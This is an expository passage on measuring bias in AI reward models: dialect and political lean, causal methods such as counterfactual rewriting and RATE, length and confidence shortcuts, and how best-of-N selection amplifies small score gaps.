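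The machine translations are one likely reason for the difference. When AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules, they gave it 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. Some published examples look more like typing errors than dialect. "Diversity" becomes "divusity", "manage" becomes "manned", and the answer to a division problem becomes "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5." A reward model that gives "divusity" a lower score may be responding to a misspelling, which is arguably a real fault in the text.

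Mire and colleagues also ran a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles AAL. Its average estimate for the better responses rose only from 0.06 to 0.10 after translation. The average was 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts and 0.19 for their standard English versions. If AAL itself caused the penalty, the penalty should have been larger for the human-written texts, but it wasn't. However, the classifier was trained on tweets, so it may underestimate AAL in a formal answer about identity theft.

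The human-written test also has a weakness, because tweets don't answer a request. Mire and colleagues gave the reward models an empty prompt followed by the tweet, unlike the conversations the models were trained on. The StereoSet results showed that an unusual format can reverse a reward model's preference, so the mixed results on tweets don't show that these models are unbiased.

Another possible explanation is that the edited text was at a disadvantage in both tests. In the machine-translated pairs, the AAL version is the edited one. In the tweets, the AAL version is usually the original and the standard English version is someone's paraphrase, which may be flatter or clumsier. A reward model that scored original writing higher, regardless of dialect, would favour standard English in the first test and AAL in the second.

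Mire and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and call for pairs written by AAL speakers in the usual prompt-and-response format. Until someone tests such pairs, the penalty for AAL as people write it is unknown, because the effect size of 1.03 measures the penalty for one program's version of AAL.

### Lower accuracy is a different harm

All 17 reward models were less accurate on the translated text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. A reward model could give both dialects the same average score and still be worse at telling good answers from bad ones in AAL. That would be unequal quality of service, which correcting the average scores wouldn't fix.

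In these results, a larger penalty for translated text didn't mean a larger loss of accuracy. RM-Mistral-7B had the largest penalty but lost only 2 points of accuracy, which wasn't significant, while Qwen1.5-7B-Chat had the smallest penalty and lost 6 points.

Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the amount of editing rather than the dialect, because the translation may have damaged the two responses unequally. In four of the eight failures that Mire and colleagues published, the worse response was just a number or a one-line refusal, which the translation rules changed little or not at all. The better response was usually longer and full of altered spellings. For the division problem, a reward model ranked the wrong answer, "22.5", above the garbled version of the correct one.

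### Whether to answer in the same dialect

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers in the same dialect as the prompt. The prompt's dialect made very little difference. When prompts were in standard English, the models scored standard answers 0.62 standard deviations higher on average than answers translated into AAL. When prompts were translated into AAL, the gap was still 0.57.

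Ordinary language models show a similar tendency. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six models it tested predicted a standard English continuation more easily than an AAL one, even after AAL text. The results varied more when the models had to choose between two continuations after AAL text. Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, but Gemma-3 chose AAL 63.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no preference.

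It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reply in AAL to someone who writes in it. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found an AAL chatbot less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. If users dislike such replies, part of the score gap reflects quality rather than bias. Other AAL speakers may feel differently, and Mire and colleagues argue that AAL speakers should have a say in the decision.

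Preferring standard English in an answer is easier to defend than judging people by their dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had language models rate tweets on positive and negative traits. Tweets in African American Language (AAL) tended to score lower on the positive traits and higher on the negative ones. A preference for formal style in chatbot answers wouldn't explain that pattern.

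### Changing only the dialect of the prompt

People who write to a chatbot in AAL will often get answers in standard English, so it matters whether a reward model scores the same answer differently when the prompt's dialect changes. Elle (2026) tested this in *The Dialect Tax* with ten reward models and 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAL. The correct answer stayed the same, so any difference in its score came from the prompt.

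The effects were small, with *d* no larger than 0.25 in either direction for any type of problem. Averaged over the ten models, answers to programming problems scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt was in standard English. Answers to logic problems scored 0.08 points higher when the prompt was in AAL, and answers to planning problems scored 0.14 points higher. Scores for mathematics problems did not differ significantly.

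The results also varied between reward models. Five gave significantly higher scores under standard English prompts, three gave significantly higher scores under AAL prompts, and two showed no clear difference. Two models from the research institute Ai2 had gaps in opposite directions, although both were versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the base model gave scores 0.41 points higher under standard English prompts, and the one built on the instruction-tuned model gave scores 0.19 points higher under AAL prompts.

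These gaps compare scores across prompts, so the changes of sign may mean little for how the models would choose between answers, and the small effects don't show that the models are fair.

Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The scores are comparable because all the answers shared a prompt. But this is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, because "lil" and "Calculate" differ in meaning as well as dialect, and neither is a sensible answer.

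Elle checked whether the paired texts meant the same thing by comparing their embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. The similarity between AAL tweets and their standard English versions was 0.92 out of 1. Texts with 5% of their characters replaced at random were even more similar to their originals, at about 0.96. Typing errors can make a text worse without changing its meaning, so similar embeddings don't establish equal quality.

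The study's clearest evidence of harm comes from problems with known answers. Language models were about 3 percentage points less accurate on these when the question was in AAL, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. This result doesn't depend on any reward model's scale, and it suggests that AAL causes more trouble than unfamiliar spelling alone would.

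### Political lean in models trained on facts

People disagree about what equal quality would mean for political statements. If a reward model gives a higher score to a statement in favour of climate regulation, the score may reflect the statement's politics or its accuracy.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three existing reward models on 13,855 pairs of political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote each pair, one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style and length. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

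Those models had learned from annotators' choices, which could reflect their politics. So Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: questions that invite common misconceptions, claims about entities in Wikipedia, science questions, and obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models. They trained three sizes of the language model Pythia on each dataset, and the models favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of the 12 combinations.

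The political lean depended on the topic. The table combines the paper's overall political effect with its adjustment for each topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so the sizes of their numbers aren't comparable.

| Topic | Existing reward models | Trained only on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | -1.37 | -0.07 |
| Renewable energy | -0.86 | -0.11 |
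| Labour unions | -0.67 | -0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | -0.54 | -0.12 |
| Healthcare | -0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | -0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of reward model slightly favoured the right-leaning statements about taxes. The truth-trained models favoured right-leaning statements more strongly on the death penalty.

### Four explanations for the lean

The lean would reflect a difference in quality if the left-leaning statements were more accurate. Some probably are, since a statement that denies human-caused climate change is false. But if accuracy explained most of the lean, the truth-trained models should have leaned furthest left on topics with a strong scientific consensus. They leaned only slightly left on climate change and more than three times as far on labour unions, where many disagreements are about values.

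Style is another possible explanation. If false statements in the training data often contain "not", and right-leaning statements do too, a reward model could penalise both for the same word. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the obvious facts and falsehoods, it leaned the same way as the larger models, so style may explain that result. On the other three datasets, its results didn't match theirs, so simple word patterns are an unlikely explanation there. The test doesn't rule out tone or confidence, which depend on more than three words at a time.

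The lean could also come from associations that Pythia learned in pretraining. Fulay and colleagues found little political content in the truth data and removed what they found, so the models must have learned a less direct link between truth and politics. If reliable-looking sources in the pretraining data more often expressed left-leaning views, a model trained to reward reliable-sounding text might also reward those views.

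*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) gives some support for this. It classified about 300,000 documents from the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open language model, and labelled 4.2% left-leaning, 1.5% right-leaning and the rest neutral. But Pythia was trained on different data, and a count of documents doesn't show which ones a model associates with truth. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues more generally that reward models get some of their values from pretraining.

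The larger truth-trained models usually leaned further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Large Means Left*, where they gave language models a German test that matches voters with parties. A larger model may know more facts, but it may also pick up more associations between politics and style, so the trend doesn't show which explanation is right.

Finally, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more careful or more persuasive. Fulay and colleagues checked the statements for relevance and quality, but they acknowledge that generated text can carry the generator's biases. Using 13,855 pairs reduces random error, but it would not remove a consistent difference between the two sides.

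Another useful test would be to train the same models with the true and false labels swapped. If the political lean also reversed, it would depend on what the models learned about truth. If the lean stayed the same, the truth data would be very unlikely to have caused it.

Another approach is to keep the claim fixed and change only who makes it. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, note that in observational data, AI assistants rate posts by Republicans as less accurate. The ratings alone can't show whether those posts contain more false claims or the assistants distrust the party. AlDahoul and Zaki therefore attached randomly generated profiles to claims that fact-checkers had already rated. They varied the poster's party only on politically neutral claims, so that the party wouldn't make a claim seem more or less plausible.

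In their main results, some training made models slightly more likely to call a claim false when the poster had a lower-status job, but the effect was under one percentage point and appeared only in two models trained with versions of an open recipe called Tülu 3. None of seven commercial models showed this effect. The claims were identical whatever the poster's job, so differences in accuracy can't explain the effect. But the design can't show whether a model treats left-wing and right-wing claims fairly, because those claims have to differ.

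### Is a left-leaning model inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models will lean left if they succeed in being harmless and honest, as developers train them to be. Being harmless in practice means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which overlaps with progressive values. Being honest means following the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. On this view, a researcher who treats the lean as a fault is in effect objecting to those aims.

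The argument is strongest on matters of fact. If one party's supporters more often hold a false belief, an accurate model's answers will contradict them more often. Giving the false claim equal weight would make the model look more neutral but would also make it less accurate. Hagendorff counts much of the political gap as quality, while many of the studies he criticises count it as bias.

He cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence and suggests that truth training moves models left because the models accept the scientific consensus on climate and public health. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The truth-trained models leaned only slightly left on climate change and very slightly right on healthcare. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open.

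The argument about harm depends on which values developers choose. Hagendorff acknowledges that conservatives may give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' alignment goals leave these out. If so, different goals could produce a different political lean. He also cites research linking left-led governments with lower inequality and better public health. Those links are correlations, and some conservatives would dispute treating lower inequality as a measure of success.

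Separating questions of fact from questions of policy also helps. Whether the climate is warming has a correct answer, but whether to tax carbon also depends on how people weigh costs, fairness and freedom. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a similar division, holding models to factual accuracy and honesty everywhere but leaving room for different views on legitimate trade-offs between values. Under this approach, a score gap caused by a false claim would be acceptable, but a gap between two accurate statements about a carbon tax would need another justification.

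Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence, in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, that a strong lean is avoidable on policy questions. They chose 20 American issues, such as abortion and gun control, on which people disagree mainly about values. They had 7,434 people state their positions and rate AI responses without knowing which model had written them. On every issue, at least one response won high approval from both sides.

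The most successful format gave one short paragraph to each side and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Average approval of these responses differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and was less than 10% lower than approval of responses written to support the reader's own side.

Stray and colleagues found that, without special instructions, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama got more approval from liberals on average, while Grok didn't. A left lean is common but not universal among leading models. Hagendorff could reply that Grok's developer set out to avoid a left-leaning model, and that a balanced response can give harmful views undeserved respect. Approval also doesn't show that a response is accurate or harmless. Still, if nothing in a balanced response is false or abusive, it is hard to see why honesty and harmlessness would require the model to take a side.

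A model's measured political lean also depends on the test. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) points out that many studies make models choose between fixed answers, which rules out a balanced reply. In its test, an instruction-tuned model that could answer freely gave neutral answers covering several perspectives to all 84 political prompts. Harrison reports that a small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral and that users trusted those answers more.

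*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) accepts part of Hagendorff's premise, because it holds that no model can be completely neutral. But it argues that developers can approximate neutrality and describes eight ways to do so. The impossibility of perfect neutrality doesn't mean every model must lean left, or lean as far as current ones do.

Fulay and colleagues' pairs also offer no balanced option, so a reward model has to score one side higher unless the two scores tie. Stray and colleagues published 1,600 responses, including balanced and one-sided ones, along with ratings from people on both sides of each issue. Researchers could score those responses with reward models and check whether the balanced ones score higher, and whether the scores follow one side's approval more closely than the other's.

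## Isolating the effect of one attribute on a score

Only part of a score gap comes from the scorer's direct response to the group attribute. To measure that part, researchers estimate how much a text's score would change if only the attribute changed. The average of these changes is called the average treatment effect, a term from medical trials.

The naive estimate of an attribute's effect is the difference in average score between texts that have it and texts that don't. Suppose a researcher collects 100 real appointment notices about women and 100 about men, and the notices about women score 0.3 points lower on average. If small firms appoint more women and also make more typing errors, the gap includes the effect of the typing errors. Collecting 10,000 notices would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove that effect.

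The average treatment effect compares two versions of the same text:

$$\text{ATE} = \text{average of } \big[R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big]$$

*R* is the score, *y*<sub>1</sub> is the text with the attribute, and *y*<sub>0</sub> is the same text without it. Both answer the same prompt *x*, so subtracting one score from the other cancels the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores for each prompt. Normally only one of the two versions exists, and the researcher has to write or estimate the other.

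The measured effect also depends on the starting texts. A scorer might give lower scores to notices that use "she" when they come from engineering firms, but not when they come from schools. If most notices about women come from schools and most notices about men come from engineering firms, the average effect of swapping the pronoun will be smaller in the notices about women. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) found that these averages can differ substantially for real reward models, so a study should state which texts its average covers.

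### Swaps, templates and human-written pairs

Replacing a few words by rule gives the tightest control, but it needs a complete word list. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) criticises methods that swap one word at a time, which would turn "He and his friends are too jovial" into "She and his friends are too jovial". *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) used hand-made word pairs as a baseline but left some words unchanged, such as "transition" in texts about transgender people, because they had no plausible replacement. A scorer may then give a half-changed text a lower score because it is muddled.

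A swap can also make a true text false. If a notice names a real chief executive, changing "she" to "he" introduces an error, and a scorer that has learned who runs the company may lower the score because of the error. Writing the texts about invented people avoids this problem.

With templates, researchers write the sentences themselves so that the swap always works, but the results may apply only to those sentences. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used 240 pairs, but the pronoun refers to the worker in only 120 of them, or two per occupation. A pronoun also makes up much more of a one-line template than of a 400-word article, so the effect could be much smaller in real news.

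Neither method works for dialect, which affects grammar and spelling throughout a text. People can rewrite a text in the other dialect, but this is slow, and their paraphrases may differ from the originals in more than dialect. Mire and colleagues combined two human-written collections, which contain 2,019 and 346 pairs.

### Model rewrites

A language model can rewrite text far more cheaply than people can. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60. But *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) says a rewrite cannot perfectly change one attribute and leave everything else intact, so it treats model rewrites as approximations.

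When rewriting fails, it is usually because the model makes changes nobody asked for, such as correcting typing errors, shortening sentences or making the tone more polite. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* tried to limit this by generating up to 16 rewrites of each text and keeping the one most similar to the original, as measured by the average of BLEU and BERTScore. This probably removes the worst rewrites, but BERTScore itself has gender biases, and a rewrite can closely resemble the original while changing the wrong few words.

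### Regression on measured features

If nobody can write a second version, researchers can measure other features of the texts and adjust for them. A simple regression for the appointment notices would be

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 \cdot \text{woman} + b_2 \cdot \text{length} + b_3 \cdot \text{typing errors} + \text{remainder}$$

"Woman" is 1 for notices about women and 0 for the rest, so *b*<sub>1</sub> estimates the effect of gender among notices with the same length and number of errors. This estimate is correct only if the equation has the right form and includes every feature that affects the score and differs between the groups.

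Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, use a method that gives some protection against a badly chosen equation:

$$\hat{\tau} = \text{average of } \big[g(1,z) - g(0,z)\big] + \text{average of } \big[w\,(Y - g(a,z))\big]$$

*Y* is the actual score, *a* is 1 or 0 for the attribute, and *z* stands for the other measured features. The function *g* predicts the score from *a* and *z*. The term with *w* corrects the predictions using their errors and gives more weight to texts that are unusual for their group. For example, a notice about a man gets a large weight if its other features are typical of notices about women. In the simplest version, *w* is 1 divided by the estimated probability that a text with those features would be in that text's group, with a minus sign for texts without the attribute. The estimate is correct on average if either *g*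 or the weights are right.

Both still depend on the choice of *z*. A few word categories may miss something important, while a long list of numbers from a language model captures more but may reveal the attribute almost perfectly. If every notice that mentions children is about a woman, there are no comparable notices about men, and the weights become extreme.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, so they knew the true effects. As they raised the number of word categories in *z* from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the truth. They also used Reddit posts to compare two weight-loss drugs and checked the estimates against a clinical trial. Most estimates had the right sign, but every 95% confidence interval included zero as well as the trial's result. Regression on real text can therefore be too imprecise to show even the direction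 of an effect.

Adjustment can also overcorrect. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a regression that subtracts the estimated effect of length from a reward model's scores. The reward model's accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the better response was the more elaborately styled one, and rose from 50% to 80% when it was the plainer one. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the adjustment had mostly replaced a bias toward elaborate responses with one against them.

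Whether to adjust for a feature depends on what is being tested. If a generator writes shorter notices about women than about men, a test of the scorer should hold length fixed, but a test of the generator shouldn't, because the shorter notices may be part of the generator's bias.

### Rewriting the text twice

RATE, which Reber and colleagues developed, reduces the effect of unwanted edits by comparing two rewritten texts. A language model first rewrites the original to flip the attribute and change nothing else. It then rewrites the result to flip the attribute back. The researcher scores both rewrites, subtracts one score from the other, and averages the differences over many texts.

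Suppose the original is a notice about a man that contains several typing errors.

| Version | Person described | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Man | Yes | 1.0 |
| First rewrite | Woman | No | 2.0 |
| Rewrite back | Man | No | 1.7 |

Comparing the two rewrites, which are both free of typing errors, gives an effect of 0.3 points for describing a woman instead of a man. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 1.0 point, because the language model also corrected the typing errors. The corrections account for the other 0.7, which is the difference between the original and the rewrite back, both of which describe a man.

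Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted edits don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, so the model is as likely to fix typing errors when it changes a man to a woman as when it does the reverse. The second is that the unwanted edits have an additive effect on the score:

$$R = A(\text{attribute, unchanged features}) + E(\text{features the rewriter may change})$$

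Subtracting one rewrite's score from the other leaves the difference in *A* plus the difference in *E*. If the edits follow the same pattern in both directions, the difference in *E* averages to zero.

The additive assumption would fail if a scorer deducted more for typing errors in notices about women than in notices about men. Neither rewrite contains typing errors, so RATE would measure the effect of gender only in error-free text and miss the extra deduction.

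The proof also assumes that the side effects of the second rewrite, back to the original attribute, replace those of the first, but in practice they could accumulate. Suppose each rewrite makes a text blander and lowers its score by 0.1 points. If the original notices describe men, the version about a woman has been rewritten once and the version about a man twice, so RATE overestimates the effect of describing a woman by 0.1. If they describe women, RATE underestimates the effect by 0.1. Using equal numbers of both cancels the error.

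### How well RATE worked

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on an attribute that should have no effect on the score: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored -7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite starting with a consonant scored -5.6, and when GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score was still -5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would imply that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across the dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more errors, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

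In another test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the scorer and estimated the effect of review length, which should be close to zero. They selected reviews so that the share of long ones rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative reviews. The naive estimate changed a great deal. The single-rewrite estimate drifted downward but stayed fairly close to zero, and RATE's estimate hardly moved.

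They also estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores. This effect should be positive. As they made helpful responses more likely to also be complex, the naive estimate grew, while the estimates from both rewriting methods stayed roughly constant. On several leading reward models, the naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for helpfulness and complexity, and smaller for sentiment.

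These results show that rewriting twice can remove a confounder if the rewriter treats it the same way in both directions. The vowel test is close to an ideal case because GPT-4o fixes typing errors whatever the first letter is. It doesn't show that RATE works for gender, dialect or politics, which Reber and colleagues didn't test.

One published example shows how RATE can do worse than a single rewrite. A chatbot's answer called bouillabaisse a "great example" of a seafood soup, and the dataset labelled it as not positive. The answer scored 0.100. The first rewrite called the soup "wonderful" and scored 0.102, and the rewrite back called it "disappointing" and scored 0.051. The estimated effect of positive sentiment is 0.002 points with a single rewrite and 0.052 with RATE. The original was neither gushing nor hostile, so the rewrite back ended up more negative than the original. The same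 could happen with a notice that originally gave no clue to a person's gender or race.

### Applying RATE to gender and dialect

For gender, the main risk is that the rewriter adds stereotyped details. If it sometimes mentions children when it changes a man to a woman but removes nothing when it changes a woman to a man, the edits differ by direction. Replacing pronouns by rule is safer when possible.

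The risk is greater for dialect. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' attempts at AAL often contained grammatical errors and reinforced stereotypes. Rewriting into standard English probably does less damage, because models write it all the time.

Suppose a scorer has no preference between the dialects, but rewriting a text into AAL makes it clumsier and lowers its score by 0.5 points. If the original is in AAL, the first rewrite is good standard English and the rewrite back is clumsy AAL, so RATE reports a 0.5-point penalty for AAL. If the original is in standard English, the first rewrite is clumsy AAL and the rewrite back is good standard English, which gives the same false penalty. Both estimates would be wrong, so their agreement would not be evidence that the scorer penalizes AAL.

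It is uncertain how clumsy current models are in AAL. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated model-written continuations at least as coherent as the human originals and at least as much like something a Black American might say. But they also rated some of the model-written text as having more AAL features. For one collection, GPT's continuations averaged 1.18 on this rating, and the originals averaged 0.18. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers flagged 35% of ordinary models' continuations of AAL posts as exaggerated. Both studies tested continuations, so the problem may be smaller for rewrites, where the model has a text to follow.

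In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers rated the converter's rewrites 7.97 out of 10 for realism. Checking RATE this way would also require ratings of rewrites into standard English.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* filters tweets by rewriting them in both directions. A language model translated 17,479 tweets from African American Language into standard English and back. The researchers then asked other models to label the sentiment of all three versions. They kept only tweets whose back-translation got the same label as the original and was judged natural by native speakers. Among these tweets, the standard English version got a different label from the original 13% of the time with Gemma-3 and 48% with Llama-3.1-70B.

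The figure for Gemma-3 is good evidence that dialect or the translation into standard English affected its labels, because the model was otherwise consistent. When it gave the original and the standard English version the same label, it also gave that label to the back-translation 99% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B did so only 59% of the time, so much of its 48% may be random variation in its labels. The filter doesn't fully remove such variation, because an inconsistent model will sometimes give two versions the same label by chance.

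### When "all else equal" has no clear meaning

Better rewriting can't isolate the effect of a political position when changing the position also changes the claim's accuracy or subject. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a left-wing or right-wing position on climate change affects a score. No rewrite of "Human activity is warming the planet" changes its politics while keeping both the claim and its accuracy. A denial would be false, and an accurate statement that conservatives would welcome, such as one about the cost of a carbon tax, would be about a different subject.

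A researcher can keep the claim the same and change only who makes it, as AlDahoul and Zaki did, or change only the vocabulary. For example, "estate tax" and "death tax" refer to the same tax in the United States, so if swapping the terms changes the score, the accuracy of the claim can't be the reason. These tests measure the effect of the speaker or the wording, but they don't show whether a scorer treats left-wing and right-wing positions fairly.

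Gender raises the same problem when it is part of the news, because a version about a man would be a different story.

### Checking the comparison

Readers who don't know which version is the original can check whether both are equally good. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, three native speakers compared pairs of continuations in random order. They chose the more natural one or marked a tie, and separately flagged exaggerated dialect. Separate questions are more useful than one overall rating because the answers show what went wrong.

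Language models can check rewrites more cheaply than human raters, but less independently. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two models rated how well rewrites of 50 response pairs changed one feature without changing the others, and one of those models, GPT-5-mini, had written the rewrites.

Deliberately worse text is a useful control. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a language model to degrade one aspect of an answer's quality while changing as little else as possible. A scorer should rate the degraded version lower. If it doesn't, a gender effect near zero may only mean that the scorer is insensitive to the text. The irrelevant sentences in StereoSet serve a similar purpose, and Elle is sceptical of reward models that choose them.

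Researchers should also vary the prompt and other details of the set-up, because an added instruction can shrink or reverse a reward model's preference, as it did in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests. Changing the prompt's wording made less difference in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*. After AAL text, Phi-4 chose the standard English continuation 60% of the time when asked for the "best" continuation, 67% when asked for the "most likely" and 63% when asked for the "most stylistically consistent".

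Phi-4's result reversed when the researchers cut the sentences at the midpoint instead of at a carefully matched place. It chose the AAL continuation 60% of the time, up from 40%. With the midpoint cut, the standard English continuation often had missing or repeated words where it joined the AAL text, and these grammatical errors could explain why the model chose it less often.

Resampling shows how much a result depends on the particular texts. Ghazaryan and Dönmez drew a new set of pairs at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of results. For Skywork's log-odds of preferring the female version to the male one, the range was -1.31 to -0.73, which shows a clear preference for the male version. For ArmoRM, it was -0.22 to 0.29, which is compatible with a small preference either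 way. When several pairs come from one template or news event, they should stay together when resampling because they aren't independent evidence.

Researchers should also report results by occupation or group, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Eurus had large gaps for individual occupations, but their signed average was only -1.2 points.

### A protocol for the executive example

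A publisher that wants to know whether a scorer marks down news about female executives could proceed as follows.

1. Collect 200 appointment notices, half about women and half about men, and replace the names with invented ones. Set aside any notice in which gender is part of the news.
2. Swap the pronouns, names and titles by rule, and have an editor read every result.
3. Show readers both versions of a sample in random order, without saying which is the original, and ask which is clearer and more natural.
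4. Make two degraded copies of each notice, one without the starting date and one with a few typing errors.
5. Score every version under three differently worded prompts, and compare only scores for the same notice under the same prompt.
6. Calculate the average differences, and get the intervals by resampling whole notices. Report separate results for each prompt, for each industry, and for notices originally about women and men.

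The results might look like this:

| Change to the notice | Average change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Man to woman | -0.05 | -0.08 to -0.02 |
| Starting date removed | -0.20 | -0.25 to -0.15 |
| Typing errors added | -0.12 | -0.16 to -0.08 |

If readers found the swapped versions equally good, the scorer is biased against notices about women, and this bias lowers their scores by about a quarter as much as leaving out the starting date does. If the original notices about women scored 0.3 points lower on average, the scorer's response to gender explains only about a sixth of that gap, and the publisher should look for other differences between the notices. If readers found the versions about women clumsier, the publisher should fix the swaps and score the notices again before concluding that the scorer is biased.

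## Length and style effects, and using a biased score to select or train

Irrelevant features such as length can create a score gap between groups even if the scorer doesn't respond to the group itself. These features matter more when a developer uses the score to select texts or train a model, because both processes favour whatever raises the score.

### How length and confidence affect the score

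Longer answers are often more complete, and more confident answers are often right, so annotators tend to choose long, confident, well-formatted answers. A reward model trained only on those choices can learn to reward length and confidence even when they don't make an answer better. It then scores padded answers and confident but wrong answers too high.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models for such shortcuts. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words. They then had a language model pad the correct answer to about 477 words and repeated the comparison. Padding doesn't make an answer incorrect, so the correct answer should score higher than the incorrect one as often as it did before.

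All five models failed this test. The oldest preferred correct answers when they were padded but did no better than chance when they weren't. Several newer models did the opposite, ranking the correct answer first less often when it was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. A reader may reasonably dislike padding, but a padded correct answer should still rank above a wrong one.

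One of these newer models, a Skywork model built on Llama, still gave somewhat higher scores to longer responses across a broad set of prompts (correlation 0.27). The direction of a length effect in one kind of text therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

The results for confidence were more uniform. All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front. When the correct answer was hedged this way, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

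Any of these shortcuts could produce a score gap between groups. If people in one group hedge more often, a reward model that penalizes hedging will score their answers lower on average, even when the answers are accurate. A matched pair that changes only the group and keeps the hedging the same would miss this gap.

### A preference for familiar models' styles

Reward models may also favour text that resembles the output of particular language models, perhaps because those models wrote much of the training data. Fein and colleagues measured this with ten open language models and 4,800 responses. For each response, they compared how well one model predicted the text with the median of the other nine, then correlated the result with the preference score.

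The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the style of a typical language model accounts for about 1% of the variation in how the responses rank. But every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models, whose styles account for 4% to 16% of the variation.

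Style can create a gap between groups' scores even if it explains only a small share of the variation in scores. Suppose one group uses a certain chatbot to polish its writing, so its texts are one standard deviation closer to that chatbot's style than another group's texts. If the correlation between closeness to that style and score is 0.3, and style is the cause, the first group's texts will score about 0.3 standard deviations higher.

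The correlations don't show that style is the cause, because the responses also differed in quality. A language model that is unusually good at predicting clear answers would correlate positively with any competent scorer. Fein and colleagues also pooled responses to different prompts, and typical scores may differ from prompt to prompt. Correlating the two measures within each prompt would remove this second problem.

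### What selection does to a small gap

Suppose a prompt leaves the new chief executive's gender open, and a language model writes "he" in half of its drafts and "she" in the other half. The drafts are equally good on average, but the reward model adds 0.3 points for "he". If two drafts differ only in the pronoun, that implies only a 57% preference for the "he" draft. Scores among drafts with the same pronoun also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The developer selects a draft by best-of-N.

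| Drafts generated (N) | Chance that the kept draft says "he" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 64 | 77% |
| 256 | 81% |

The imbalance grows because the winning draft comes from the top of the score range, where a small scoring advantage has the most effect. Among drafts that score close to the average, "he" and "she" are about equally common. Among drafts 1.2 points above the average, "he" outnumbers "she" by 2.7 to 1, and at 1.8 points above, by 4.5 to 1.

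The effect can also build up over repeated rounds. If the developer trained the language model on the best of every 16 drafts, and the model exactly copied the balance of pronouns in those selected drafts, 71% of its new drafts would use "he". A second round of selection would raise the share to 86%, and a third to 94%.

The gap's effect depends on the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead of 0.6, choosing the best of 16 drafts would raise the share of "he" only to about 54%.

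### Grading a model with the score that trained it

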